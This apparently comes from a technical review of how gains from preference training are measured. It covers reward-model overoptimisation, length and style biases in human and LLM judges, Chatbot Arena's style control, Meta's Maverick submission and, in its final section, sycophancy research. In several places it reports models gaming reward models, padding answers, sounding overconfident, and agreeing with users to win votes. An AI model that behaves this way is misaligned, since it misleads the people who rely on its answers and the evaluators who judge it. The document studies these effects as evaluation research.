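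*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive RLHF versions that Meta trained on top of one SFT stage. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons and retrained its reward models as the data came in. To save money, however, it tracked progress between versions mainly with its own reward models, with GPT-4 as an extra judge, and used human raters to confirm the major versions. The series therefore provides less human evidence about each version than the number of versions suggests.

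Reward model scores are a poor measure of chatbots trained to maximize them. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and building a reward model from each half. They trained a chatbot on one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Crowdworkers' ratings of Anthropic's chatbots also did not match the gains that reward model scores predicted.

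Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as the human rater in 63 percent of its test pairs, and in 81 percent of the pairs in which the rater had called one answer significantly better. Some changes are easier to notice by reading samples, which is how the team found that version 3 was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. The first versions used only rejection sampling, which trains the model on the best of several answers as scored by the reward model, and the team added PPO later. The steps between versions therefore combine new preference data, better reward models and a new algorithm, although all of these belong to preference training.

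The Llama 2 team also had a reason to stop collecting demonstrations. After gathering 27,540, it compared 180 human-written answers with the SFT model's and found that the model's were often competitive. When a model already writes about as well as the people writing its demonstrations, more demonstrations add little, but people can still choose the better of two answers. This supports Habryka's side of the 2023 argument by giving a reason why preference data might improve a model when supervised data no longer does.

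In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) provided evidence for Christiano's side. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. In a human study, raters judged the resulting model's answer equal to or better than that of OpenAI's RLHF model text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases, and equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent. Raters therefore strictly preferred text-davinci-003 in 35 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 57 percent.

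LIMA is strong evidence that a pleasant, useful chatbot doesn't require RLHF. It doesn't show how much RLHF adds, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 were built on different base models, and a stronger base model might have made up for the lack of RLHF.

### Human tests by stage in 2026

Few human tests in recent open work follow one model through its training stages. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) come close in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, but only in the narrow field of answering in keeping with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven scholars spent about a year producing 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs in Arabic and English, which the researchers added to an existing training recipe for a 4-billion-parameter model.

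They trained three models, each with an SFT stage followed by DPO. The baseline used only the recipe's original data. The second was also trained on the scholars' example answers during SFT, and the third used those answers during SFT and the preference pairs during DPO. The experiment therefore measured what new data added to each stage, and did not compare a model with DPO to one without it. Three senior scholars judged the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which.

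After training on the example answers, the model won 51.3 percent of judgments against the baseline and lost 14.4 percent. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. Adding the preference pairs produced a much smaller change, with 28.0 percent wins and 20.9 percent losses. The p-value was 0.166, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Every prompt in the preference data also appeared in the SFT data, and in 91 percent of the pairs the preferred answer was one that the experts had written or edited. SFT had already trained the model on most of the preferred answers before DPO began, so the results do not show that demonstrations matter more than preferences. Sencar and colleagues did not test the preference pairs without the example answers, so their study has the same accounting problem as the four-model design.

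The judges also disagreed a lot. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 overall and 0.04 for the comparison that isolated the preference pairs. All three judges had helped define the framework they were applying, though each separately preferred the models with the new data to the baseline.

The size of the gains in this study also depends on how ties are counted. If we leave out ties and comparisons where both answers failed, training on example answers added 221 Elo points and training on preference pairs added 51. If we count them as half a win for each side, the gains are about 135 and 25. The same judgments give the same ranking either way, but each gain is 40 to 50 percent smaller with the second method.

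*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blind comparison between a model trained with reinforcement learning on open-ended prompts and the base policy, which lacked that training. By majority vote, human raters preferred the trained model in 50.7 percent of comparisons and the base policy in 8.7 percent. Four LLM judges preferred the trained model in 57 to 62 percent and recorded fewer ties. The human raters were not experts, and the researchers present the test as a diagnostic check on their automatic scores. The test is reasonable evidence that people noticed an improvement from this stage, but it only weakly indicates how large the improvement was.

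### What a preference leaves out

A win rate measures how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's on a particular set of prompts, and it counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. Suppose the SFT model tells the baker everything useful about the dense loaf, and the RLHF model gives the same advice a little more clearly. The RLHF model could win 85 percent of such comparisons and still be hardly more useful to the baker.

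Some researchers record how strong the preference is. Meta's raters for Llama 2 chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts a win only when the rater calls an answer better or much better. Ouyang and colleagues also asked the contractors to rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. Because papers define a win differently, a 60 percent win rate in one can't be compared with 60 percent in another.

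Preference tests can also miss whether a reply is correct. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, so the test gives little weight to questions where expertise matters most. They separately counted invented facts on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text. InstructGPT made something up in 21 percent of those cases and GPT-3 in 41 percent, which is evidence of more accurate answers that the 85 percent preference rate alone does not provide.

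The people who judge the answers are usually not the people who wrote the prompts. The InstructGPT contractors saw a customer's prompt and had to guess what the customer wanted. Their instructions put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final test. Many raters may also prefer longer answers simply because they are longer, which would favour any stage that makes answers longer.

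The contractors and crowdworkers in these experiments did not send the emails or carry out the plans they preferred, so the experiments did not measure how well the replies worked in practice. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred their online model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 percent of the time, a lead of about 49 Elo points, but they warned against reading this as a forecast of performance on real tasks.

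### How Chatbot Arena works

Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, avoids one of these weaknesses because the person who votes also wrote the prompt. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for one model, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote and discards votes from conversations in which a model has revealed its identity.

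At first the site updated its ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. A model that won did better or worse out of its victory depending on its opponent's rating at that moment, so the order of the votes affected the result. This makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a released model usually stays the same. The site therefore switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once. It looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising

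Σ ln P(winner beats loser)

over all votes, with a tie counted as half a win for each side. Only the differences between ratings affect the probabilities, so the site fixes the overall level by convention. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*.

Smaller groups can run the same kind of contest. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on low-memory fine-tuning, rates chatbots in two parallel tournaments, one judged by humans and the other by GPT-4.

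The Arena's ratings depend on its visitors, who choose to come and bring prompts that interest them. Its operators have since added a correction for the style of answers. The ratings also assume that one number can describe a model's strength against every opponent, an assumption that failed in the InstructGPT data.

Even a perfect Arena rating would be little help in separating the effects of training stages, because Arena compares finished products. If one company's model leads another's by 50 points, the two may differ in pretraining data, size, demonstrations, preference data, reinforcement learning and the instructions each company places before a conversation, and the votes measure the combined effect of these differences.

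## How longer answers inflate the gain from preference training

Preference training usually makes a chatbot's answers longer, and judges tend to favour longer answers. A preference-trained model can therefore beat its SFT version partly by writing more, even when the extra text isn't useful. The size of the effect varies a lot between datasets.

### How a slight lean becomes a large one

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length throughout preference training, using Meta's open 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three preference datasets. WebGPT holds 19,600 comparisons in which people judged answers to open questions. Stack holds 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical question sites, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that a language model wrote under different prompts, one of which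 might ask for an unhelpful reply. For each dataset, the researchers took a public SFT model, trained a reward model, ran PPO and compared answers to 500 new prompts.

The inflation starts with the raters, who choose longer answers slightly more often than shorter ones. On the WebGPT dataset, always picking the longer answer matches the human choice in 55.7 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

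The reward model then learns length as a shortcut. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to one prompt, the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Yet the model scored the human favourite higher in only 61.5 percent of new pairs, about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. To see why, the researchers recorded how far the model scored each preferred answer above the rejected one over several passes through the data. The gap stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model had found little to tell the answers apart. The few large gaps followed length closely, and the most confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the rater had preferred the shorter answer.

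Reinforcement learning can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a model that nearly always writes at length. Suppose a reward model had learned only that raters choose the longer of two answers 55.7 percent of the time. It would score the longer answer 0.23 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.23) is 55.7 percent. Singhal and colleagues set the drift penalty β at 0.04. With that penalty, the best solution to the RLHF objective would multiply the SFT model's odds of giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300. Real training runs move towards that solution but stop before they reach it.

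In the last step, a judge with the same lean compares the two models and scores the longer answers as better.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model picks the preferred one | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
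| Average tokens after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |

DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, although it uses no separate reward model. The preference data causes the lengthening more than the algorithm does. Declining to answer is often harmless and short, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on people's judgments of harmlessness, longer answers tended to get lower scores. PPO with that reward model did not lengthen the answers.

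### Non-length reward gain

PPO raised the average reward-model score on all three datasets. To measure how much of the rise was unrelated to length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared the SFT and PPO models' scores within each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers from both models in each bucket.

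Here is the calculation for an invented case with 100 answers from each model.

| Tokens | SFT answers | SFT score | PPO answers | PPO score | Gain in bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 60 | −0.6 | 10 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100–119 | 30 | 0.0 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 120–139 | 10 | 0.4 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The SFT model's average score is −0.32 and the PPO model's is 0.25, a gain of 0.57. The gain not due to length is (70 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.0) / 200 = 0.095, or 17 percent of the total. The rest comes from PPO shifting answers from the low-scoring short bucket to the high-scoring long one.

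In the real data, the non-length gain was 0.02 of 0.82 points on WebGPT (2 percent), 0.25 of 0.94 on RLCD (27 percent) and 0.48 of 0.89 on Stack (53 percent). Stack may have the largest share because its SFT answers were already close to the 256-token limit, which left PPO little room to lengthen them.

The 2 percent figure is shaky because a length bucket can only show a gain if both models wrote answers of that length, and on WebGPT the lengths of the SFT and PPO answers hardly overlapped. The researchers therefore ran PPO again with three times the drift penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The share of the improvement that didn't come from length was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack. Most of the WebGPT improvement still came from length, but the total improvement there was only 0.20 points.

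These are all shares of the reward model's scores, and they don't measure how many human votes length would win. The reward model's formula predicts that a lead of 0.82 points on WebGPT would win 69 percent of comparisons, but the judge in this experiment chose the PPO model's answers only 58 percent of the time. If the score overstates the gain, a share of the score is a poor guide to the same share of people's preferences.

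### A reward that only measures length

Singhal and colleagues then removed human preferences from the process. They replaced the reward model with a formula that looks at nothing but the number of tokens:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The reward was based on answer length, with a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, so an answer of 100 tokens scored 0.64 and one of 156 scored 1. The researchers ran PPO with this reward and compared the result with the SFT model. A simulated panel of 12 annotators, which ran on OpenAI models including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, judged the answers. The researchers warned that the panel might favour long answers. As a further check, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

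The table gives each method's win rate against the ordinary SFT model, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

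The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences, which reflects badly on the reward models. But the last row shows that length doesn't explain the whole gain on two of the three datasets. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons, no better than chance, while the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. On RLCD, the longest SFT answers were also longer than the length-only model's and won far less often. A judge that simply rewarded length would have ranked the longest SFT answers higher on both datasets.

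PPO with the length-only reward must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the drift penalty is the reason. Padding and repetition would take the model far from its SFT version, so the easiest way to lengthen an answer under the penalty may be to add description, which readers like. The result without the penalty fits this explanation, since answers still got longer but won no more often than expected by chance on WebGPT and RLCD. Picking the longest of eight random answers may have a different problem, because an answer sometimes runs long when the model loses track of what it is saying. The Stack results can't separate these explanations, since every method there wrote about 250 tokens and won 57 to 59 percent of the time.

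The test weakens the case for crediting the preference data more than the case for crediting reinforcement learning, because PPO improved on SFT by this judge using no preference except one for longer answers. The gain was also modest, with a 7-billion-parameter model winning 58 percent of comparisons judged by a simulated panel. InstructGPT beat its SFT baseline in 73 percent of human comparisons, and this test can't show how much of that larger lead came from length.

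### Length that carries information

Raters may prefer a longer answer because it is correct, as one sample from the WebGPT experiment shows. The question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The SFT model gave a short, wrong answer, paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options at length with some muddled chemistry. A rater who prefers the PPO model's answer is rewarding a correct choice, although always picking the longer answer would produce the same vote. In another sample, the SFT model explained in one sentence why adults don't fall out of bed, and the PPO model spread much the same explanation over a long paragraph that ended by calling it mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

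Attempts to remove the length effect from training gave mixed results too. On Stack, the researchers balanced the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and the panel preferred them to ordinary PPO's in 57 percent of comparisons. So preference training on that dataset could improve answers without lengthening them. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between score and length. An explicit penalty for long answers made training fail on WebGPT and Stack, and on RLCD it gave shorter answers that lost to ordinary PPO's.

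### Correcting the votes

Correcting the evaluation is easier than correcting the training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did so for human votes two years before InstructGPT. They trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, one group with supervised learning on human-written summaries and another with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. To adjust for this, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of winning, to the comparisons with the human-written reference summaries:

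ln( P(win) / P(lose) ) = a + b · ln( length of summary / length of reference )

Each model has its own a, and b is the effect of length. When a summary is as long as the reference, the logarithm is zero, so a alone determines the win rate. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised one. Adjusting for length lowered the feedback model's win rate against the reference summaries by about five points, to about 65 percent.

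This is better evidence about people than the WebGPT shares because the votes were human, and about two thirds of preference training's apparent gain remains after adjusting for length. But it applies to summaries, where the task limits how long an answer can usefully be. The adjustment also removes some real improvement. The feedback models improved on coverage, which raters scored by how much of the post's important information a summary contained. A longer summary has room for more information, so part of what the regression attributes to length is content that readers wanted.

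A simpler remedy is to change the question put to raters. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers asked raters to treat each summary's length as its budget and say which summary used its budget better. With these instructions, length had no significant effect on the ratings. The method needs raters who can keep this rule in mind, and it suits summaries better than replies to customers, because customers don't set a length budget.

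The best-known length correction for chatbots was made to AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The designers did not correct for length at first, because human raters had also tended to prefer longer answers, and developers learned to exploit this preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could be done by adding one sentence to the prompt of a GPT-4 Turbo model. This model was itself the baseline, so its usual win rate was 50 percent. It won 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9 percent when asked to be concise. Asking for detail therefore added 14 points without any training. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, PPO with a reward model raised the win rate against SFT only 8 to 13 points above 50 percent,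 though the two studies used different judges.

Dubois and colleagues predict each verdict of the judge with a regression that has three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (length_m − length_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The logistic function is 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve as in a reward model. The first term is the difference in strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is how strongly length sways the judge for this model. The tanh flattens the effect, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The third term accounts for the difficulty γ of the instruction x. After fitting the regression, the researchers delete the length term and average the predicted win rates over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its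 answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose that for one instruction the strength term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the difficulty term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Length then adds 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.21), or 55 percent. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent, so the model is predicted to win only because its answer is longer.

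On the March 2024 leaderboard, correcting for length reversed the order of two models. One was an open model built by tuning a Mistral base model with DPO. Its entry used the best of 16 attempts at each instruction. Its answers were 28 percent longer than the baseline's, and it won 34.9 percent of comparisons. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote answers 32 percent shorter than the baseline's and won 29.0 percent. After the correction, the open model had 30.0 percent and Claude 3 Opus had 40.4 percent. Open models that had gone through preference training generally fell the most, which fits the suspicion that they had gained from the judge's preference for longer answers. The correction also reduced the effect of the prompts. Win rates had ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent depending on the prompt, and afterward they ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

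Correcting for length raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Arena's visitors may themselves favour long answers. A developer can also game the corrected score. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the best ones at full length. Without a constraint on φ, the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Mildly constraining φ lowered it to 12.2 percent.

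A harder problem is that the regression estimates φ from answers whose length the model determined. If a preference-trained model writes more on subjects where it is more accurate, φ includes some of the effect of that accuracy, and the corrected win rate understates the stage's contribution. The raw win rate overstates it whenever the judge rewards padding. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption, and a comparison at equal length doesn't suit a customer who needs a full answer.

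### Reward models and judges since then

Preference training can still make answers much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports RLHF on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts with an LLM judge, the average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward that takes length into account, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain comparable to or better than that of ordinary GRPO. For this model, most of the judged improvement did not require longer answers, though other biases of the LLM judge may have contributed to the gain.

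The gain from preference training can be unsound even when answers stay short. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ran GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers got shorter, but the model expressed more confidence than its accuracy warranted and got fewer open factual questions right. Its score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both problems. When a model can no longer raise its reward by writing more, training pushes it towards whatever else the reward model scores highly, such as sounding sure.

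Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, developers have to examine the answers the newly trained model writes and track several traits at once. Of 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training, the researchers found none that reported the evidence needed to show the bias was gone.

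Some reward models are now biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 480. A reward model without a length bias would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without padding. An older model based on the DeBERTa architecture did so much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with the padded answers, even ranking concise wrong answers above long correct ones. Preference training with such a reward model could favour answers that leave out useful steps.

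LLM judges also differ in whether they prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers, in which one answer was an expansion of the other to nearly three times its length. Each model's score was the share of its verdicts for the long answer minus the share for the short one. Llama 3.3 (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones (−0.12). The sample is small, and one summary line in the paper contradicts these figures by saying that every judge preferred the shorter answers. When the short answer was instead a complete answer cut off early, all five models usually preferred the complete one.

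Another test of recent judges found almost no preference for length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, though the researchers warn that they used a single set of instructions and one way of measuring length. Padding only the worse of two answers detects judges that reward padding but misses those that penalize it, because a judge that penalizes padding still picks the better answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore padded the better answer as well.

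A correction like that of Dubois and colleagues can adjust for a judge's preference for either longer or shorter answers, because φ is negative when the judge penalises length. Raw win rates are not adjusted in this way. A 2023 judge may therefore have overstated what preference training added to a model whose answers had doubled in length, and a newer judge that prefers concise answers could understate it for the same pair of models.

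## How formatting, tone and automated judges inflate the gain

Correcting for length does not remove the effects of formatting and tone. Two answers to the baker can have the same number of words, but one explains the dense loaf in a plain paragraph, with a "probably" where the cause is uncertain. The other praises the question, lists three causes under bold headings and never hedges. If the baker's message hinted that the flour was bad, it agrees. Preference training can change all of these habits at once, and a judge who likes the second style will raise the trained model's win rate whether or not its answers help the baker more.

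### Five criteria and one verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested how LLM judges weigh style against other qualities. They used the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, on which the judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4. The models were mostly differently tuned versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, plus the untuned base model and a few others. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to ask for an overall preference and a separate one on each of five criteria. They then repeated the test with four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and correlated each criterion's score with the overall score.

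| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A model's style score alone therefore predicted its overall score almost exactly. One tuned 8-billion-parameter model ranked above GPT-4, and Feuer and colleagues attribute this to the tuned model's wordy, didactic and blandly polite replies.

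The 0.999 correlation doesn't prove that the judges decided by style. The same judge gave both marks, and a judge that liked an answer's content may then have given it a higher style mark. The 0.881 correlation for correctness fits either explanation, and Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria overlap. The result does show that asking a judge for separate marks doesn't produce separate measurements, so a developer couldn't subtract the style mark and treat the remainder as a measure of substance.

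### Editing one model's answers

A second experiment is better evidence about causes because the researchers edited the answers directly. They took the answers of the highest-scoring model, which had been trained with DPO, and applied one type of edit at a time to all of them. To add factual errors, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for instance turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o mini made the other edits, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claim. It compressed the answers as far as possible, made them repetitive and bland, or rewrote them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone. A judge then scored each edited set.

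| Edit | Loss of score | A score of 50 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | 8% | 46 |
| One wrong fact | 13% | 43.5 |
| Concise | 63% | 18.5 |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 2 |

A model could lose far more for brevity than for errors. If SFT made a model's answers terse and preference training made them fuller and friendlier, this judge would report a large improvement even if both models made the same mistakes.

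The size of each loss depends on the size of the edit, though, and nobody matched the edits for size. One false statement in a long answer may be a small change, while an "obnoxious and irritating" tone throughout is a large one. Compressing an answer as far as possible can also remove explanation that a reader needs, even if every fact survives. The test used a single benchmark, and to save money, GPT-4o mini both judged the edited answers and made most of the edits. The ranking of penalties is good evidence that this judge is lenient towards errors, but another judge might not show the 63 percent loss for brevity, since some newer ones prefer shorter answers.

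People can be lenient in the same way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

An LLM judge can also favour particular models. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, cites evidence that LLM judges prefer answers from their own model family and tend to pick whichever answer comes first. Arena-Hard-Auto addresses the order effect by judging each pair twice with the positions swapped. The preference for the judge's own family is harder to remove. Developers often use language models to choose the preferred answers for training, too, and if a model from the same family then judges the chatbot, the win rate partly measures how well the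 chatbot has learned that family's preferences.

Feuer and colleagues also compared leaderboards, using eight leading models. Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers. The human votes had correlations of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, which had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. These figures are rough because they come from only eight models, but they suggest that LLM judges reproduce much of what Arena's visitors like, and that what visitors like is only partly what the other tests measure. The team's tests of models before and after DPO suggest the same.

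### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, tried to separate the two in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes "style control", which adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula: length in tokens, and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic( s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

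Here s is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, and each z compares the two answers on one feature:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing by the sum makes z measure the difference relative to the total, so an answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives z = 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. LMSYS then rescales each z so that the four can be compared. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the γs together from all the votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

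Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56 percent of votes between otherwise equal models, and one with the same lead in lists would win 51 percent. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

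Some models nonetheless moved a long way when LMSYS controlled only for formatting.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models start at rank 6 because models can share a rank. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, small versions of larger products, had ranked level with much bigger models but fell 5 and 12 places. Claude 3 Opus rose 6. LMSYS also reported that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its rank didn't change on the overall leaderboard and improved by one place on the leaderboard for hard prompts.

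The four features don't include tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a version of the regression that also counts emojis and sorts answers into five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Neither regression has a separate term for confidence, praise or agreement with the user, so votes that a model wins by sounding sure still raise its score.

The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, according to the notes to its public dataset. The corrected ranking appears to be the default for ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company switched the search leaderboard to the uncorrected formula in August 2025 because style affects votes differently there, an exception that makes sense only if the correction was the default elsewhere. In March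 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. In these votes people favoured the model on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Since May 2026 the regression has included a term to correct for each bias.

### The Maverick that Meta submitted

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a model customised for voters can differ from the one that developers can download. Ahmed Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, announced that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had an Arena score of 1417, but Meta released a different version for download. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced Al-Dahle's post.

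LMArena responded within days, writing on 8 April that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (also quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, with prompts, answers and votes, and promised to add the downloadable version. The Decoder (2025), a news site, found that the winning style was longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. According to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* coverage, the downloadable Maverick then ranked below rivals that were months old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

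The gap between the two versions of Maverick is probably the clearest public example of a model gaining votes because it was tuned to win them. We can't attribute the gap to a training stage, because we know the purpose of the customisation but not how it was done. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta trained Llama 4 with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. A change to any of these could have made the answers longer and more cheerful, and so could a different system prompt, which Arena lets companies choose.

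The experimental version stayed competitive on raw votes. An example calculation in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, using votes released in July 2025 and no style control, ranks it ninth with 1067 points. The leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 1124.

LMArena tightened its rules after the episode. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that submits a model before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Companies may still test several variants anonymously and release the one they like, which favours variants with lucky scores. If ten variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 15 points too high. Arena therefore marks such a score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the release.

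### Agreement with the user

Some voters found Maverick's manner irritating. A reader commenting on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, complained that it was hard to find an answer that didn't open by praising the question. This complaint is anecdotal, but researchers have measured a related habit, telling users they are right, which is known as sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a source of sycophancy in the preference data. They had GPT-4 label the traits of the answers in about 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons, then fitted a regression on those labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

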